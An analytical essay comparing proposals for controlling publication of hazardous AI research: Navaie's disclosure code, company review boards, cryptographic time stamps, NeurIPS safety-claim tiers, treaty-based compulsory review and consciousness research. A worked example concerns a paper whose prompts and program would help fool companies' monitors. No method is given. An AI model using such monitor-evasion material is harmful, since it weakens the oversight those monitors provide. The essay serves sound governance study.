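2. **Expected harm.** The committee guesses that publishing everything would create a 10% chance of an extra theft costing $20 million, an expected loss of $2 million. Publishing only the explanation would create a 2% chance, an expected loss of $400,000.
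3. **Possible mitigations.** The companies could retrain their monitors in about three months. Until then, leaving out the prompts and the program would remove most of the help to criminals.
4. **Disclosure level.** The team publishes the paper with redactions (L1). It gives the prompts and the program to the affected companies and two outside research teams under controlled access (L2).
5. **Review.** The committee will reconsider when the companies confirm a fix, or after six months if that comes first.

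The figures are invented, and a real committee's figures would often be little better than guesses. Writing them down still helps, because someone who disagrees can say which one is wrong. But the form doesn't cover the downsides of the restriction. In this example, customers of a company that fixes its monitor slowly might go six months without knowing that they need to take precautions.

The form doesn't suit the training method well. Its first part is about who could misuse the material, but the method's author worries about engineers using the method exactly as intended. The committee would also struggle to name a condition for release, because there is no fix to wait for.

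The make-up of the committee is also a problem. Where the expertise is proprietary, a company may use its own safety team in place of the outside expert. It still needs a named outside reviewer if the research is presented as reducing the risk of catastrophic or deceptive failures, and a standing body that keeps minutes if people will rely on the research to release a system or make policy. Both requirements depend on how people will use a claim, which is a poor guide to how dangerous the material is. The training method is not presented as a way to prevent a catastrophe, so a company could apparently judge it with a committee of only its own employees.

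Navaie also does not say whether the members vote or have to agree. Suppose each of three members independently has a 20% chance of wanting to restrict a harmless result. If one objection is enough, the committee will restrict it 49% of the time, compared with 10% under majority voting and less than 1% if all three must agree.

### Names, a public log and appeals

The members sign a public log entry, and the published paper names them. The entry gives the disclosure level, the kinds of material withheld and the review date. Navaie hopes people will reason more carefully when their reputations are at stake, and wants anyone who objects to have a particular person to argue with.

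Naming the people who make each decision probably discourages lazy decisions, but it may also make committees too cautious. If a criminal uses a published prompt, everyone can see who approved it, but hardly anyone will notice if a restriction delays a useful defence by a year. A spy could also use the names to learn who has seen the material.

Anyone who objects can argue that the restriction is too broad, that the committee was not independent enough, or that the restriction has outlasted its review date. A second committee then reviews the case. At least half its members must be new, which means at least two on a committee of three.

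This is an improvement on Conjecture's rules, under which a single coordinator settled doubtful cases. Its main weakness is that objectors have to argue without seeing the material. The log gives only a basic rationale, so a critic of the imaginary university team might never learn that its committee had assumed a 10% chance of theft. Publishing the completed form, with the dangerous details removed, would help. So would having restrictions lapse when a committee misses its review date, since the code only requires the committee to consider wider release at that point.

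### The evidence for the code

Navaie reports two small studies. In the first, one person examined ten alignment papers for signs of good practice. Nine substantively discussed their limitations or remaining risks, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its main claim.

The 95% confidence interval for that last result runs from 0 to 27.8%. If 27.8% of all alignment papers cited such a check, a random sample of ten would include none about 4% of the time. So the practice is probably uncommon, though one person did all the coding and might have missed something. A larger study, with two coders and at least 30 papers, is under way.

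The result is weaker evidence of whether anyone ever checks alignment research, because it doesn't count replications done after a paper is published. A method that dozens of laboratories have since rebuilt would still count as unverified if the original paper reported no outside check.

The second study tested whether people could apply the code's scoring system, which gives a paper 0, 1 or 2 points on each principle. One person did most of the scoring for eight well-known papers, and a second person independently scored three of them. That produced 24 pairs of scores, which matched 83% of the time. Some of these matches would have happened by chance, so Navaie also reports a weighted kappa of 0.79. This statistic compares the actual disagreement with what chance would produce:

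$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{actual}}}{D_{\text{chance}}}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Each $D$ is the sum of the squared gaps between the two scores, so a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap. If the four mismatched pairs each differed by one point, the actual total is 4. Two people assigning those same scores at random would have a total of about 19.

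That is good agreement, but 24 scores from three papers are a very small test, and the comparison leaves out the other five papers. Navaie's summary also wrongly reports that independent verification scored near zero in every group of papers. The results table gives an average of 0.75 for papers on human feedback and 1 for those on interpretability and robustness. A score of 1 means strong internal checks without an outside one, so Navaie may still be right that independent verification is generally lacking.

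Neither study tests whether the ladder prevents harm, or even whether two committees would choose the same level for the same result. Researchers could investigate the second question with few resources by giving several committees the same 20 invented cases and calculating kappa for their decisions. Navaie proposes a later trial in which a conference, funder or laboratory adopts the code for some projects and compares them with others. Until then, Navaie describes the code as a well-specified but unvalidated proposal.

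### Review boards inside companies

Soon after the release of GPT-4, Wasil and colleagues proposed that each company trying to build AGI set up a review board with at least one member from its technical safety, governance and security teams. The board would read a paper's abstract, decide whether the paper needed a full review, and then recommend publishing all, part or none of it. Wasil and colleagues suggested a time limit such as two weeks, and expected only about three to ten decisions to need full review at the rate companies then published. Each company would decide whether the recommendations were binding.

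A board of employees can see everything and answer quickly, but it gives outsiders no say. Its members may also fear retaliation if they oppose a paper their managers want to publish, a risk noted in the proposal. Navaie's outside reviewer has less to fear from those managers.

The earlier proposal has better questions, though. Before a major release, researchers would fill in a questionnaire that covers competition as well as misuse. One question is whether the company would feel pressure to move faster if another group released the same work. For a method that cuts training costs by a third, the answer is yes. Other questions are about how much the release would help incautious developers, what would happen if everyone published work of this kind, and whether sharing with a few safety researchers would achieve most of the benefit. Navaie's committee could handle the training method more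 sensibly by adding these questions to its form.

Wasil and colleagues cite research suggesting that checklists reduce fatal complications in surgery. However, nobody can confirm an answer about the future pace of AI the way surgeons can confirm most checklist items on the spot. Wasil and colleagues also warn that people may fill in the form to justify a decision they have already made, so they encourage researchers to consult the board before starting a project, when changing course is easier.

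### Protecting credit with a time stamp

Someone who keeps a discovery private may see another person publish it and get the credit. The physicist Robert Hooke dealt with this in the seventeenth century by publishing the letters of his law of springs in alphabetical order: *ceiiinosssttuv*. He later rearranged them into *ut tensio, sic vis*, "as the extension, so the force". The anagram showed that he had known the law earlier without giving it away. (Wasil and colleagues print a different Latin phrase, which does not fit the letters.)

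A modern researcher can do the same with a digital fingerprint. A program turns her paper into a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters a single letter. She gives the string to a service that records the date, or posts it where nobody can change it later. When she releases the paper, anyone can run the same program and confirm that the strings match. If the text is short, someone could find it by guessing, as someone did with the title of Anthropic's lattice paper. To prevent this, she should add a long random number to the text before making the fingerprint, and reveal the number later.

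Wasil and colleagues propose that researchers put each hazardous paper in an encrypted private repository, with a time stamp and a statement of why they did not publish it. They would release the paper when another team published something sufficiently similar. If nobody did so within a set period, they could publish it anyway. The training method would then have a condition for ending the restriction that does not depend on a fix, which it lacked under Navaie's form.

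A fingerprint proves the date even if the paper never leaves its author's computer, so the repository adds a target for thieves without making the proof any stronger. But a repository that listed how many papers each person had deposited would expose a dishonest researcher who privately stamped ten contradictory theories and revealed only the one that turned out to be right.

The time stamp also protects only part of the credit. Wasil and colleagues expect the two teams to share the citations, and somebody has to judge whether their papers are similar enough for that. An early-career researcher may need a job years before anyone rediscovers her result, and a sealed paper will not impress an employer who can't read it. A time stamp would have let the research group ACS prove later that it had its unpublished ideas in early 2023, but it probably would not have brought in money for salaries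 in the meantime.

Releasing the whole paper could also be a mistake. If a rival publishes a method that saves 10% of the computing power, and the sealed paper describes a version that saves a third, the author should release only the part that is already public. The proposal's exemption for urgent safety work would cover cases where the whole paper should be released.

### Making secrecy weaken the claim

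Another approach lets authors withhold evidence but limits what they may conclude from it. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes this rule for papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, that claim an advanced model is safe enough.

Authors who publish their evidence could make their claim at full strength. Those who show it only to a confidential panel could make a strong but qualified claim. Those who show it to nobody could mention the result as background, but could not use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or ready for release. Reviewers could challenge the authors' choice among these three tiers, and the panel could decide that supposedly sensitive material was safe to publish. The panel would have five to seven members from government AI institutes and from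 universities with no ties to the authors. It would review no more than five papers a year at first.

This gives authors a reason to restrict less, which Navaie's scoring does not. A paper can get full marks for transparency under Navaie's scoring while withholding its evidence, as long as its authors list what is missing, explain why, and state who can get access and when the restriction will be reconsidered. But the NeurIPS plan covers only claims that a model is safe. The researcher with the training method makes no such claim, so they would face no penalty whether they published the method or kept it secret.

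### Review by an international authority

All these rules depend on researchers or their institutions agreeing to them, but a proposal from MIRI's technical governance team would make review compulsory. It builds on *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues under which governments would neither pursue superintelligence nor permit work that brought it materially closer. The treaty would ban some AI research and put other research under supervision.

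*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways governments could check compliance with such rules. One is to make high-risk organisations and researchers submit supervised work to the authorities before publication, so that inspectors, perhaps helped by AI, can confirm that none of it is banned. Another is to have them register their plans in advance, mainly to prevent people from doing banned research by accident. The American precedents are strict. Information about nuclear weapon design is secret from the moment someone produces it, and the government can forbid the publication of patent applications that affect national security.

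A compulsory review would solve the unilateralist's curse among people who obey it, but would do little about those who don't. Scher cites a finding that developers needed no more than eight advanced chips to create about half of the new techniques in two leading models. Nobody could reliably find every group of chips that small. Scher therefore expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the best way to find secret projects.

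Scher deliberately leaves open which research to ban. The training method would very likely qualify, because the restrictions are meant to stop better methods from making AI more capable. But much interpretability and alignment work is borderline, and Scher describes no way for an author to challenge a refusal. Scher warns that governments could use such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Named reviewers and a right of appeal would matter much more here than in Navaie's voluntary code, because an author who ignored the decision could go to prison.

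### Research on conscious AI

The restrictions discussed so far protect people, but *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (Butlin and Lappas, 2025) also proposes protecting AI systems that might be able to suffer. Butlin and Lappas see little reason to think existing systems are conscious (have experiences of their own), but they consider it realistic that someone could build a conscious one.

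Butlin and Lappas propose that organisations share as much information as possible with the public, other researchers and the authorities. But a team that believed it had built a conscious system should generally not publish the full technical details, because someone could copy the system and mistreat it. Sufficiently sensitive information would go only to vetted experts and authorities. Butlin and Lappas ask organisations to commit to this publicly and voluntarily, but do not say who would do the vetting or how someone denied access could object.

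The philosopher Thomas Metzinger wanted a worldwide moratorium on research into AI consciousness. Butlin and Lappas reject this because developers pursuing other goals might create conscious systems by accident, and would need the research to notice or avoid doing so. For example, the AI design Perceiver already contains some elements of a structure that a leading theory associates with consciousness, though its makers did not intend this.

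The same argument counts against too much vetting. A list of the conditions necessary for consciousness would help a careless company build a conscious system, but every other company would need it to avoid building one. Publishing the list and restricting only the working design would make more sense.

### Driving research underground

A common objection to all such rules is that people will get round them. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) described a possible "black market" for research, in which authors whose papers were too risky for journals would release them in other ways. The work might then become more dangerous because mainstream researchers would no longer criticise it.

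The institute raised this objection against its own recommendations but thought it "highly unlikely" that the danger was large enough to justify keeping looser standards. Most people able to do innovative AI research worked for universities or companies and needed respectable publications to advance their careers. A rejected paper would also get less attention than one a famous journal had endorsed.

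This was a judgement made without data on what happens to rejected papers, and it is more convincing for universities than for companies, which can announce results on their own websites and lose little. Vishwarupe and colleagues respond to the same objection by saying that companies still want the legitimacy of peer review. That gives companies a reason to accept modest requirements, but probably not to reveal what they consider trade secrets. A ban backed by prison would create a stronger incentive to hide research, and the hidden research would be the kind the ban was most meant to stop.

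Losing criticism is a more serious problem than the institute's estimate suggests, because it also happens when everyone obeys the rules, as Thomas Kwa's team at MIRI did. Controlled access reduces this loss if the readers are competent and willing to disagree with the author.

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute worried that strict rules would let established researchers shut out everyone else, and suggested a public list of rejected papers with the reasons for each rejection. For hazardous work, such a list could guide readers to dangerous ideas. Navaie's log is safer because it includes only the kind of material withheld, though this gives rejected authors less information for challenging the decision.

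The institute also suggested that reviewers score each possible risk from 0 to 5 for likelihood, multiply by a weight for severity, and average their totals. Averaging stops one nervous reviewer from blocking a harmless paper, but it can also hide a warning. If one of five reviewers gives the maximum score to a risk with a weight of 10 and the others give it 0, the average is 10. A paper with a minor risk of weight 2 gets the same average if all five give that risk the maximum score. A committee using this method should at least have to respond to the reviewer who gave the high score before releasing the paper.
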